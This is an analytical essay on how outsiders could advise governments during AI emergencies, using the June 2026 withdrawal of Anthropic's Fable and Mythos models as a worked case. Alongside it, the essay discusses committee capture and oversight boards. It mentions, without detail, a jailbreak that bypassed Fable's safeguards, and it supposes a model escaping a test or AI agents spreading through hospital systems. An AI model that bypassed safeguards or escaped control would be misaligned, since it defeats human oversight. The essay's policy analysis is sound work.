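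A duty to answer in writing also helps when officials have overlooked something. If the Army had had to answer the woman in Madison County in writing, it would have had to find out what incinerators leave behind or admit that it did not know. But it would probably not have given up incineration, because it had stuck to that method through years of local opposition, and an organisation that committed can keep producing reasons. Only the loss of construction money forced it to test anything else. When a department has already promised a result, its advisers need the support of a body that can stop the work, and in a democracy that should normally be the legislature.

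Officials should have to answer advice before a measure takes effect, unless waiting would be dangerous. Patterson dated her letter to Osterholm 25 April 2012, six days after NIH had announced its decision, so her answers could no longer affect the outcome. Before an irreversible step, such as letting a developer release the weights of a dangerous model, a panel should also be able to require a short pause, perhaps ten working days, while it reads the answer and decides whether to alert legislators.

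Officials should also give their reasons to someone who can act if those reasons are bad. Since outsiders cannot sue under Executive Order 14409, an official who gave a panel an evasive answer would face no legal consequence. The answers should therefore go to the congressional committees that control the agency's budget as well as to the panel. A judge should be able to order an official to provide a missing answer, even if the judge cannot overrule the decision.

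These powers are useless if the official can abolish the panel. HHS ended 75 of its 273 advisory committees in 2025, according to Public Citizen, and the Union of Concerned Scientists counted 150 closures across the science agencies that year (Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026)). A statute gives a panel some protection but doesn't guarantee that it will do anything. The law still requires the NSABB, yet NIH lists only five voting members and no meeting since November 2024. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the board's charter estimates its running costs at about $147,000 a year, plus $44,000 for staff. A law creating an AI panel should set a minimum number of members, a deadline for filling vacancies and a right for members to call a meeting.

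Stronger powers for one group can also harm people who have none. Citizens' groups opposed sending hydrolysate from a chemical weapons site in Indiana to other communities, and plans for Ohio and Delaware failed. Kentucky's citizen leaders told the National Academies that the liquid went instead to an incinerator in Port Arthur, Texas, where people also objected but had little political influence. In 2008 the same leaders had to decide whether to accept a shipment to Port Arthur from three deteriorating containers at Blue Grass. They agreed to it as a single exception and helped involve Port Arthur residents before the final decision. By their account, there were no protests or lawsuits. An AI panel could face a similar choice if it asked officials to give hospitals a model before water companies. Before officials act on such advice, they should have to tell the water companies and hear their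 objections.

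## Taking part when a decision is due within hours

The rights to advise, to get a written answer or to delay a measure all take time to use. On Friday 12 June 2026, American officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw two models. That is too little time to select, vet and brief a group of outsiders, so a government that wants to hear from them in an emergency has to prepare almost everything beforehand.

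### What to settle before a crisis

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that starts a review or permits an emergency measure. An emergency procedure needs one trigger for alerting outsiders and another for using emergency powers. The first should be low and easy to check, such as senior officials meeting to discuss taking a model away from its existing users, or a developer reporting that a model has escaped from a test. The second should be much higher, such as evidence that people will probably suffer serious harm before the ordinary procedure can finish. If officials used the higher trigger for both, outsiders would hear of the matter only when the order was ready to sign.

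The outsiders can come from a standing panel whose members already hold clearances and have declared their conflicts of interest. A duty officer keeps their phone numbers and calls them all at the same time. A member who takes the call in a public place can't read a classified file there, so each member needs a secure government room nearby. Officials also need an unclassified summary that they can read out over an ordinary telephone.

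In some emergencies, officials should act before consulting anyone. If AI agents were spreading through hospital computers, an official should be able to order a data centre to disconnect the agents, then consult the panel afterwards. To use this exception, the official would sign a short statement that waiting would probably cause serious harm, and would brief the panel within a few hours of acting. A reviewer could later compare the statement with what happened, and an official who used the exception every time would soon find that hard to defend.

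An expiry date ends an emergency measure unless someone renews it, so officials have to justify keeping the measure, rather than opponents having to persuade them to end it. The review afterwards should also start automatically, because the officials who handled the crisis have little reason to ask for an inquiry and everyone else has turned to other issues.

The timetable below is one possible version, and a government could defend longer or shorter periods.

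| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Alert | The duty officer calls all seven members |
| 1 hour after the alert | Officials brief the members who have answered, if there are at least three |
| 3 hours after the alert | Members send written advice; officials may act sooner if they sign the statement of urgency |
| 2 days after the measure | Officials answer the advice and confirm, narrow or end the measure |
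| 14 days after the measure | The measure expires unless officials renew it with new written reasons |
| 60 days after the measure | An independent reviewer publishes a report |

### Whether enough members will answer

Suppose the duty officer has a 70% chance of reaching each of the seven members within an hour, independently of the others. The chance of reaching exactly *k* of them is the number of ways to choose *k* people from seven, multiplied by 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁷⁻ᵏ. That gives 0.02% for nobody, 0.36% for one member and 2.50% for two. These add up to about 2.9%, so the officer will reach at least three members about 97% of the time.

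The chance of reaching enough members depends on the rules. If the panel needs four members to proceed, the chance falls to 87%, and if it needs five, to 65%. If two of the seven have to withdraw because of a conflict of interest, the chance of reaching three of the remaining five is 84%. The first three members reached may also all come from the same group. Suppose the panel has two experts, two delegates from affected communities and three citizens chosen by lot, and must hear from at least one of each. The chance is then (1 − 0.3²) × (1 − 0.3²) × (1 − 0.3³), or about 81%. It seems better to start with any three members and keep calling the others than to require one from each group and be unable to proceed in about one emergency in five.

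The weakest assumption in the calculation is that each member's availability is independent of the others'. Members go to the same conferences, take the same public holidays and sleep at the same hours. Suppose that on four days out of five the officer can reach each member with probability 0.8, and on the fifth day only 0.3. The average is still 0.7, but the chance of reaching three members drops from 97% to about 87%.

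A network outage is worse. If it cuts each member's chance of answering to 0.2, the officer will reach three of them only about 15% of the time. An outage is also more likely in an AI emergency than on an ordinary day, because the emergency might be an attack on the telephone system. Members should therefore live in different cities and use different telephone companies, and a few should have satellite phones. They can also agree to go to a particular government office whenever their phones stop working.

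If nobody on the panel answers, officials should be free to act, but the measure should expire sooner, perhaps after three days, and they should have to keep calling. Otherwise, an official who dislikes the panel would benefit from making little effort to reach it. Unannounced test calls at night and at weekends would replace the guess of 0.7 with a measured figure. The published figure should be how often the officer reached three people at once, because an average for individual members would hide the days when too few answered.

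### What current plans say about outsiders

Most plans for AI emergencies deal with detecting and stopping a dangerous system, and give little guidance on whom officials should hear from while they decide. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined cases in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should start an emergency response, and no consensus on which warning signs matter most. Their summary recommends protection for whistleblowers and regular exercises by developers. It gives tasks to governments, developers, AI safety institutes and outside researchers, but none to civil society, unless the unspecified "other stakeholders" include civil society groups.

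The missing thresholds are a problem for outsiders as well as officials, because a panel can't be on call for an emergency that nobody has defined. But outsiders could help set the thresholds long before a crisis.

On 4 December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries, including people from government, frontier AI companies and civil society, met for a closed discussion in London as part of the annual Athens Roundtable. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* lists ideas that had notable support there, though not consensus. One was that governments should set up emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds and named leaders. Another was that regulators should hold exercises with many kinds of participants to find gaps before a real incident. The participants thought that much of today's capacity to respond exists only on paper. Aviation and nuclear power require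 emergency drills, but many organisations have never tested their plans for an AI incident.

Drills are probably the easiest way to give outsiders a practical role in an emergency. They would test whether the duty officer has the right phone numbers and whether a summary of the evidence makes sense to someone who hasn't seen it. Officials would also meet the panel before they had to rely on it. But joining a drill doesn't entitle anyone to be called in a real emergency, and the London recommendations don't include that right. Their main proposals for members of the public are to report harms and press for information.

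California's plan is much more specific. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model. Four people from outside the state government advised on them: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and cancel the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. After every order the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its guidance, according to UA.News'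 *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

This plan has a trigger, a power to act first and a compulsory review. Officials must end the shutdown when the danger is over, but this is weaker than a fixed expiry date because the officials who ordered the shutdown decide when that is. Outsiders helped to write the rules, but the published accounts don't describe a role for them in an actual shutdown. The accounts describe a right for the developer to challenge the order, but don't mention the customers who would lose the model.

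Some of the supporting measures would help an on-call panel. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the state might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). A METR staff member had told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to keep on good terms with the companies.

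All of this still needs legislation. On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted it and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return on 7 December, which leaves very little time to add a role for civil society.

In Congress, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down an advanced model. A second bill would give developers seven days to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones (*AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office). Those deadlines would get information to Congress fairly soon, but not within hours.

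Britain has refused to create a shutdown power. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed one in September 2026 as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, arguing that the government had no clear legal authority to order an emergency shutdown. The Cabinet Office replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking a model at home would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026)). This is a fair point about a model running on American computers, but a weaker one about a model running in a British data centre.

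On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment, meant to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen. Further regulations and a consultation with industry are to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the new clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the minister's pledges on serious incidents contained little definite commitment, with no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

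Britain could still face the decision after refusing the power. If a model began attacking British hospitals, ministers would presumably call its developer and ask for help. No statute would set a trigger, an expiry date or a review for that conversation, and outsiders would have no procedure for joining it.

### Cato's limits on emergency powers

Emergencies tend to move authority towards a few people at the top, who are the hardest for outsiders to reach and may keep that authority after the danger has passed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, gives examples from the Covid-19 pandemic. In Michigan, a 1945 law let the governor extend emergency declarations indefinitely until the state's supreme court struck it down. Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution in 2021 to end declarations after 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after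 governors had used the powers and opinion had divided along party lines.

Cato proposes that states limit emergency powers for AI incidents before anyone is tempted to abuse them. Before declaring an emergency, a governor would need objective, verifiable findings, possibly from a technical body independent of the company whose system caused the incident. A laboratory's warning would not be enough without outside scrutiny. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and every renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would list the powers available for an AI incident and leave out the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property.

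The time limit and the list of powers suit an on-call panel, but the requirement for independent findings is harder to apply. Cato says its reforms would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours. However, an independent body may need days to examine a model, and on the first night only the company may have evidence. A workable version would let officials act on the company's warning and end the measure automatically if no independent body had confirmed the danger within a few days.

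Unlike an advisory panel, a legislature can stop a measure, but it seldom meets at night, and it may approve whatever the executive requests when people are frightened. The panel's advice and the official response to it would at least give legislators something besides the executive's own account to consider before they vote.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted organisations for defensive security work, and Fable 5, with stronger safeguards, went on general sale. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had notified the government several times before the launch and met no objection.

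Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) and had told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI*.

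At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, responded by calling a meeting at the White House (The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*).

According to the White House, the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks before Amazon's warning, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to an earlier version of Mythos (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). The NSA was also pressing for emergency controls before Fable went on sale, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan describe.

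The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to act and that the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and described the threat only as a national security threat. A call log kept by a duty officer would settle much of this dispute.

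The 90 minutes were a deadline for removing the models without a formal order. The order came later that afternoon, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including those inside the United States and on its own staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

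Everyone known to have influenced the order was an official or worked for a company. The published accounts mention no customer, consumer group or civil liberties organisation. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, was the only independent expert known to have seen Amazon's report that week, and she got it from Anthropic, not the government. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that people defending their own software normally ask, and that the official response seemed far out of proportion. Her view deserves weight, although Anthropic chose whom to show the report to.

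### The reasons the government gave

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security noted. People outside have pieced together at least three explanations from leaks and statements:

- Users could bypass Fable's safeguards, which is the reason that officials stressed in their talks with Anthropic.
- A China-linked group might have used Mythos, as a person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.
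- Military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. Reuters found this reason in Lutnick's letter, according to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*.

These reasons call for different remedies. A developer can block a particular jailbreak or close a suspicious organisation's account without withdrawing the model from everyone. A source close to Anthropic said it had closed a telecommunications company's account several weeks earlier. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, but he applied the order to all foreign nationals and didn't explain which military uses he meant (Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*).

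Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern" and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority for it was plausible but the facts were uncertain. The Harvard Law Review essay was more doubtful, because a user who prompts a model and reads the reply never receives the model, so it is unclear that anyone has exported anything. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June. The government dropped the controls a week later.

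### How it ended, and when

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington on Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks were at an impasse. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes a letter of 30 June in which Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence for either model.

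Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models could spot the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write attack code for one flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could write it too (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). Anthropic also said that government researchers had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

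The two sides settled the matter in private letters and published no standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) warns that companies may become less open about weaknesses if disclosing them can lead to a recall. That would also hurt an on-call panel, which depends on early warnings.

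The differences between published dates and times are mostly small. Anthropic timed the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, while Herrera and Nolan put it just after 5 pm and Axios at about 5:30. Herrera and Nolan, like Axios, report that the models went offline at about 10 pm, which is consistent with "by midnight" in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Fortune's reporters placed the order four days after Fable's launch, but the launch was on 9 June and the order came three days later, on 12 June.

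The end date is more confusing because the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored public access to Fable on 1 July. The restriction therefore lasted 18 days, which *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) loosely rounds to two weeks.

### The same day with a panel on call

This hypothetical example applies the timetable above to the June order and assumes that officials met and alerted the panel at 9 am on Friday. The panel can only advise. All times are Eastern.

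| Time | What happened | What could have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 12 June, 9 am | Companies are calling officials about the jailbreak | The duty officer calls seven members |
| 10 am | Officials are asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable, by their account | Three or more members join a secure briefing; two specialists read Amazon's report |
| Noon | The same talks continue, by officials' account | The panel sends one page of advice and questions |
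| 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes | Officials make the same demand, having read the advice |
| 5:21 pm | Lutnick's letter arrives without specific reasons | The letter arrives with reasons and an expiry date; officials publish a gist |
| 10 pm | Both models are offline | Both are offline, or Fable stays on sale under a narrower order |
| Sunday 14 June | Anthropic's staff arrive in Washington | Officials answer the panel in writing |
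| Friday 26 June | Some American organisations regain Mythos | The order expires unless officials renew it |
| 30 June to 1 July | Officials lift the controls and Fable returns | Officials do this only if they renewed the order |
| 11 August | No public standard exists | An independent reviewer publishes a report |

By noon, the panel could most usefully have asked whether models already on sale could do what Fable had done. Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. A specialist could perhaps have tried that on one or two other models in about an hour. A quick trial would have proved much less than Anthropic's later tests, but it could have shown officials that they might be withdrawing one product for an ability that several others shared.

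The panel could also have pointed out that an order about foreign nationals would take the models away from Americans too, because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals. Officials may have known this and accepted it. If they didn't know, the advice might have led them to require a block on the technique first, or to limit the order to Mythos.

The panel would have had to wait until the order took effect before sending customers the gist. If it had sent it at noon, someone would probably have leaked it, and hackers would have started looking for the jailbreak while Fable was still on sale. So during the morning, members would have relied on what their organisations had already told them about how people used such models. At 5:21 pm, a few sentences would have been enough to tell customers that officials had a report that users could bypass the safeguards, that the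 order would last until 26 June, and that customers could send evidence about its effects to a named address.

The expiry date might have shortened the shutdown by only four to five days, with Fable returning on the evening of 26 June if officials had not renewed the order. But they could have renewed it, since Anthropic was still negotiating. They would then have had to write down what danger remained, which would have made it difficult to cite the jailbreak, the suspected China-linked group and foreign spies in turn without saying which of them the order was meant to stop.

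The review would probably have changed more than the panel would have. By mid-August, a reviewer with access to the letters could have reported what triggered the order, what ended it, and whether weaker models matched Fable. Other developers would have learned what might lead to a recall, and the next panel would have had an earlier case to compare with its own.

Some things would have stayed the same. Anthropic and the administration had been fighting since the spring over military uses of the company's models, and a page of advice would not have restored trust. The NSA already wanted export controls before Amazon called. If the decisive evidence was intelligence about China, the panel could not have helped unless officials had shared it. Lutnick could also have read the advice and still signed the same letter.

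The panel might also have been wrong. Suppose the jailbreak had unlocked all of Mythos's hacking abilities, and the members had urged patience because one public model produced a similar result on one easy flaw. Officials who took that advice would have left a dangerous tool on sale over a weekend. So the panel should say how sure it is and what it had no time to check, and officials should remain free to act against its advice.

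In this replay the panel adds no delay, because its advice arrives more than five hours before the letter. Even if officials had alerted it only at 1 pm, when they called Anthropic, the advice would have arrived by 4 pm. If they had alerted it only when the letter was ready to send, consultation could have added up to three hours. The models would then have gone offline at about 1 am instead of 10 pm, unless Lutnick had signed a statement that waiting three hours was too dangerous. A more certain drawback is that busy officials would have spent an hour or two briefing the panel.

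### Rasser's statutory review agency

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a permanent agency to make such judgements. He argues that people who fear companies would capture an AI regulator have the problem backwards. In his view, a form of capture already occurred in June, when one company's claims determined what happened to everyone else, although no independent body was known to have validated them.

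Congress would have to set up a body able to evaluate models and write a narrow emergency power for the government to use based on that body's findings. If Congress created only the evaluator, officials would turn to tools like export controls, which Congress designed for something else. The emergency power also depends on the evaluator, because orders would otherwise have no tested findings behind them. Rasser would build the agency around the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but with fixed terms for its leaders and protected funding. He accepts the criticism that the centre is too exposed to politics today, and treats this as a reason for the statute.

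For an acute threat, the agency could start a 72-hour emergency review. A temporary order would follow, then independent validation, and a written determination within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof, courts could review the result, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. The remedy would depend on the danger, so a narrow jailbreak might lead only to a repair and monitoring.

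This is a better way to find out whether a model is dangerous than an on-call panel. The agency would have laboratories and permanent staff, while panel members would have only a few hours to confer by telephone. Its findings could also have legal consequences. But the agency would be slower at the start. If a review had begun at 9 am on 12 June and taken the full 72 hours, no order could have followed until Monday morning, more than two and a half days after Lutnick's letter. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, attackers would have had the whole weekend to use it. Congress could solve this by letting officials impose a 72-hour restriction while the agency works. The restriction would end unless the agency confirmed the danger.

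The 30-day limit is also rather generous. Counted from that Monday, it would have let a temporary order run until 15 July, two weeks after Fable returned. A 14-day limit with one renewal would give the agency almost as long to investigate and make officials explain themselves halfway through.

The outsiders in Rasser's emergency procedure are accredited evaluators. They can establish that a jailbreak works, but they have no special knowledge of who would lose a service that night or whether those people would accept the risk of keeping it. The agency could therefore also use a panel, and the duty officer would call its members at the start of the 72 hours. The panel would report on the likely effects of a withdrawal while the evaluators tested the model, and the agency would have to respond to both reports in its written determination.

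## How participation fails and how to tell

A government can give outsiders clearances, a duty officer and a right to written answers, and still learn nothing from them. In token participation, outsiders have a formal role but no real chance to affect the decision. In capture, the interests a process is meant to govern come to control it. Members can also lose their independence and stop saying what they think, and a government can abolish the body they sit on. Each failure leaves different signs, many of them visible early enough to act on.

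### Token participation

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three governments that asked the public to comment on AI policy. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, the United States about open-weight models, and Colombia about a draft roadmap for adopting AI ethically.

| Country | Comment period | Submissions | Per million residents | What the government did next |
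|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 510 | About 19 | Published a response after five months, linking comments to planned measures |
| United States | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 326 | About 1 | Published a report in July that did not show how comments had affected it |
| Colombia | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 73 | About 1.4 | Published the final roadmap six days later, with much the same structure and content as the draft |

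Far fewer than 1% of residents took part in each country. Low turnout is only weak evidence of failure, because a consultation is not a vote, and one hospital engineer who spots a mistake can be more useful than a thousand people who send the same email. Who responds matters more than how many do. In Colombia, 42 of the 73 respondents were academics and only three were civil society organisations.

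Timing is a better sign. Colombia's science ministry released its draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened, and didn't mention the draft in the announcement that invited comments. The ministry told researchers that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and used the relevant ones. This may be true, since six days is long enough to read 73 forms, but the final roadmap didn't identify any changes based on them. In the United States, the official in charge said in a speech on 21 March that his agency had "listened to concerns" from the consultation, but the comment period didn't close until six days later.

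Aaronson and Moreno judge that all three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none was responsive. This seems harsh on Australia. Its government held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants, and it answered particular submissions in its published response, including one from an anonymous individual. It also set up a temporary expert group to design safeguards, although it lasted only until September 2024.

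Officials should publish the draft and the final version side by side, marking each change and the advice behind it. They should also list the main suggestions they rejected and say why. If they can show neither a change nor a reason for refusing one, participants can fairly call the exercise tokenistic.

### Capture and the European code of practice

A voluntary code of practice describes how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. According to the Commission's page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, and the model developers, as the code's "main addressees", also had dedicated workshops with the experts in each drafting round.

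Other participants had a very different experience, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Both organisations campaign against corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous insiders. In the general meetings, participants had to submit questions beforehand through a website where others could vote for them. They could send emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Insiders said the organisers never shared the minutes of the company workshops, despite promising to. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said officials told them there that only minor changes were still possible.

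The separate workshops have a reasonable defence, because the developers know how their models work and would have to follow the code, while the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. The Commission's spokesperson went further, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels", according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the workshops.

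It is harder to show that this access changed the text. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the list of risks that developers must assess to an optional list, and the third draft made that change. This sequence suggests influence but doesn't prove it, because the experts might have reached the same view on their own. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act told the Commission of their "grave concern" that the drafts were watering it down (ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025)).

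The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the drafting. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups raised this with the European Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups had consulted, cautioned that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that, near the end of the drafting, the Commission gave a few leading American companies exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official.

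The companies seem to have had privileged access and partial influence, but not control. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Brando Benifei, one of the legislators who had complained, said legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, but that developers had also "obtained important concessions" (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

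The companies kept their advantage after the code was published. Those that signed it meet with the AI Office in a taskforce to discuss how to carry it out. The taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026 (CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*). By then the members of the EU's advisory forum, which has seats for civil society, had been in place for less than seven weeks.

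An investigator can look for capture by recording who saw each draft first and who asked for each change. If companies win most of the disputed changes, officials should have to explain why, though the companies will sometimes be right. Equal access would prevent much of this capture. Whenever officials show a text to companies, they should send it to the other participants the same day, and they should match every company workshop with a civil society workshop in the same round. If a meeting with companies has to stay secret, an outsider with a security clearance can attend.

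### Loss of independence

A fair process can still fail if its members are afraid to speak, and the most familiar reason for that fear is money. In June 2017 Barry Lynn, who ran a programme on monopolies at the Washington think tank New America, published a statement praising the EU for fining Google €2.4 billion. Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million over the years. Within days the think tank's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, told Lynn his team would have to leave. Slaughter blamed his failure to cooperate with colleagues, and both New America and Google denied that Google had asked for his removal. But The New York Times published an earlier email in which Slaughter had warned Lynn he was putting other people's funding at risk.

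Even if Google asked for nothing, the other researchers had learned what might happen to them if they made a critical statement. The case became public because Lynn had a team willing to start a new organisation with him, but there is much less evidence when someone quietly deletes a paragraph from a report.

Fear of losing access can have the same effect. Several people who took part in drafting the European code would criticise it only anonymously. One told Corporate Europe Observatory that by staying, groups let officials "rubber stamp" the process, but that the minimum standards might fall further if they left. Reporters Without Borders walked out. Both choices were reasonable, but the groups that stayed made the process look more legitimate, and Reporters Without Borders could no longer comment from inside.

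Confidentiality makes it harder to tell whether participation is working. If a member with a security clearance says nothing about a decision, the public can't tell whether the member agrees with it, is keeping a secret or is afraid. The member may fear losing the clearance. Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* reports that appeal judges in Mark Zaid's case have questioned whether courts may review the withdrawal of a clearance.

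One warning sign is an organisation that regularly criticised an agency until it joined the agency's panel and has published nothing critical since. Another is a long run of unanimous advice on questions that divide people outside the panel. Either could have an innocent explanation, so someone independent should interview current and former members privately every year. Members should also have a right to publish a dissent once an official outside the department has checked it for secrets. Before joining, an organisation can announce what would make it resign, such as two decisions in a row without access to the evidence, so that it doesn't have to argue about whether to leave during a crisis.

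### Abolition

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews American counterterrorism programmes, many of them secret. Congress made it an independent agency with five seats in 2007. After Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, the board reviewed the programme. In January 2014 it concluded, by 3–2, that the programme was illegal and should end. It found no case involving a terrorist threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the investigation. Congress banned the bulk collection in June 2015. A presidential review group and a federal appeals court had also criticised the programme, so the board deserves only part of the credit for the ban.

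A government can disable an oversight board without dismissing anyone, by leaving seats empty. The U.S. Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board needs three members for a quorum, and it depends on the president and the Senate to fill its seats. It lost its quorum in early 2017, when members left, and did not have one again until October 2018. Before the loss, the remaining members hurried to finish several classified reports, including one on the CIA, according to The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

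In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Travis LeBlanc, Edward Felten and Sharon Bradford Franklin (Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025)). That left one member, the Republican Beth Williams. In April 2026, while Congress was deciding whether to renew Section 702 surveillance, the board's staff published a report that largely praised it. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported that civil liberties groups questioned the findings. The praise may have been justified, since the full board had also called the programme valuable in 2023. But a majority had then wanted judges to approve searches for Americans' messages, and by 2026 nobody was left on the board to write a dissent. An almost empty board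 can therefore be more misleading than an abolished one, because reports are still published in the board's name.

LeBlanc and Felten sued. In May 2025 a district judge ruled their removal unlawful, finding that the board's "structure and function" showed that Congress had meant to protect its members (Nonprofit Issues' *DC Court voids termination of directors*). In July the D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The judges said that Congress must use very clear language to limit the president's power to remove officials, and the board's statute has none. Courts sometimes infer a limit for bodies that decide legal cases, but this board only analyses and advises.

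The appeal was then on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the justices overturned a 1935 precedent and held that the president may dismiss the commissioners at will. In November, LeBlanc and Felten's lawyer argued that their case is different. Congress had moved the board out of the president's executive office and deleted a clause from its statute, and the lawyer said these changes showed that Congress wanted the board to be independent (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). By early December, the press had not reported a decision in the appeal.

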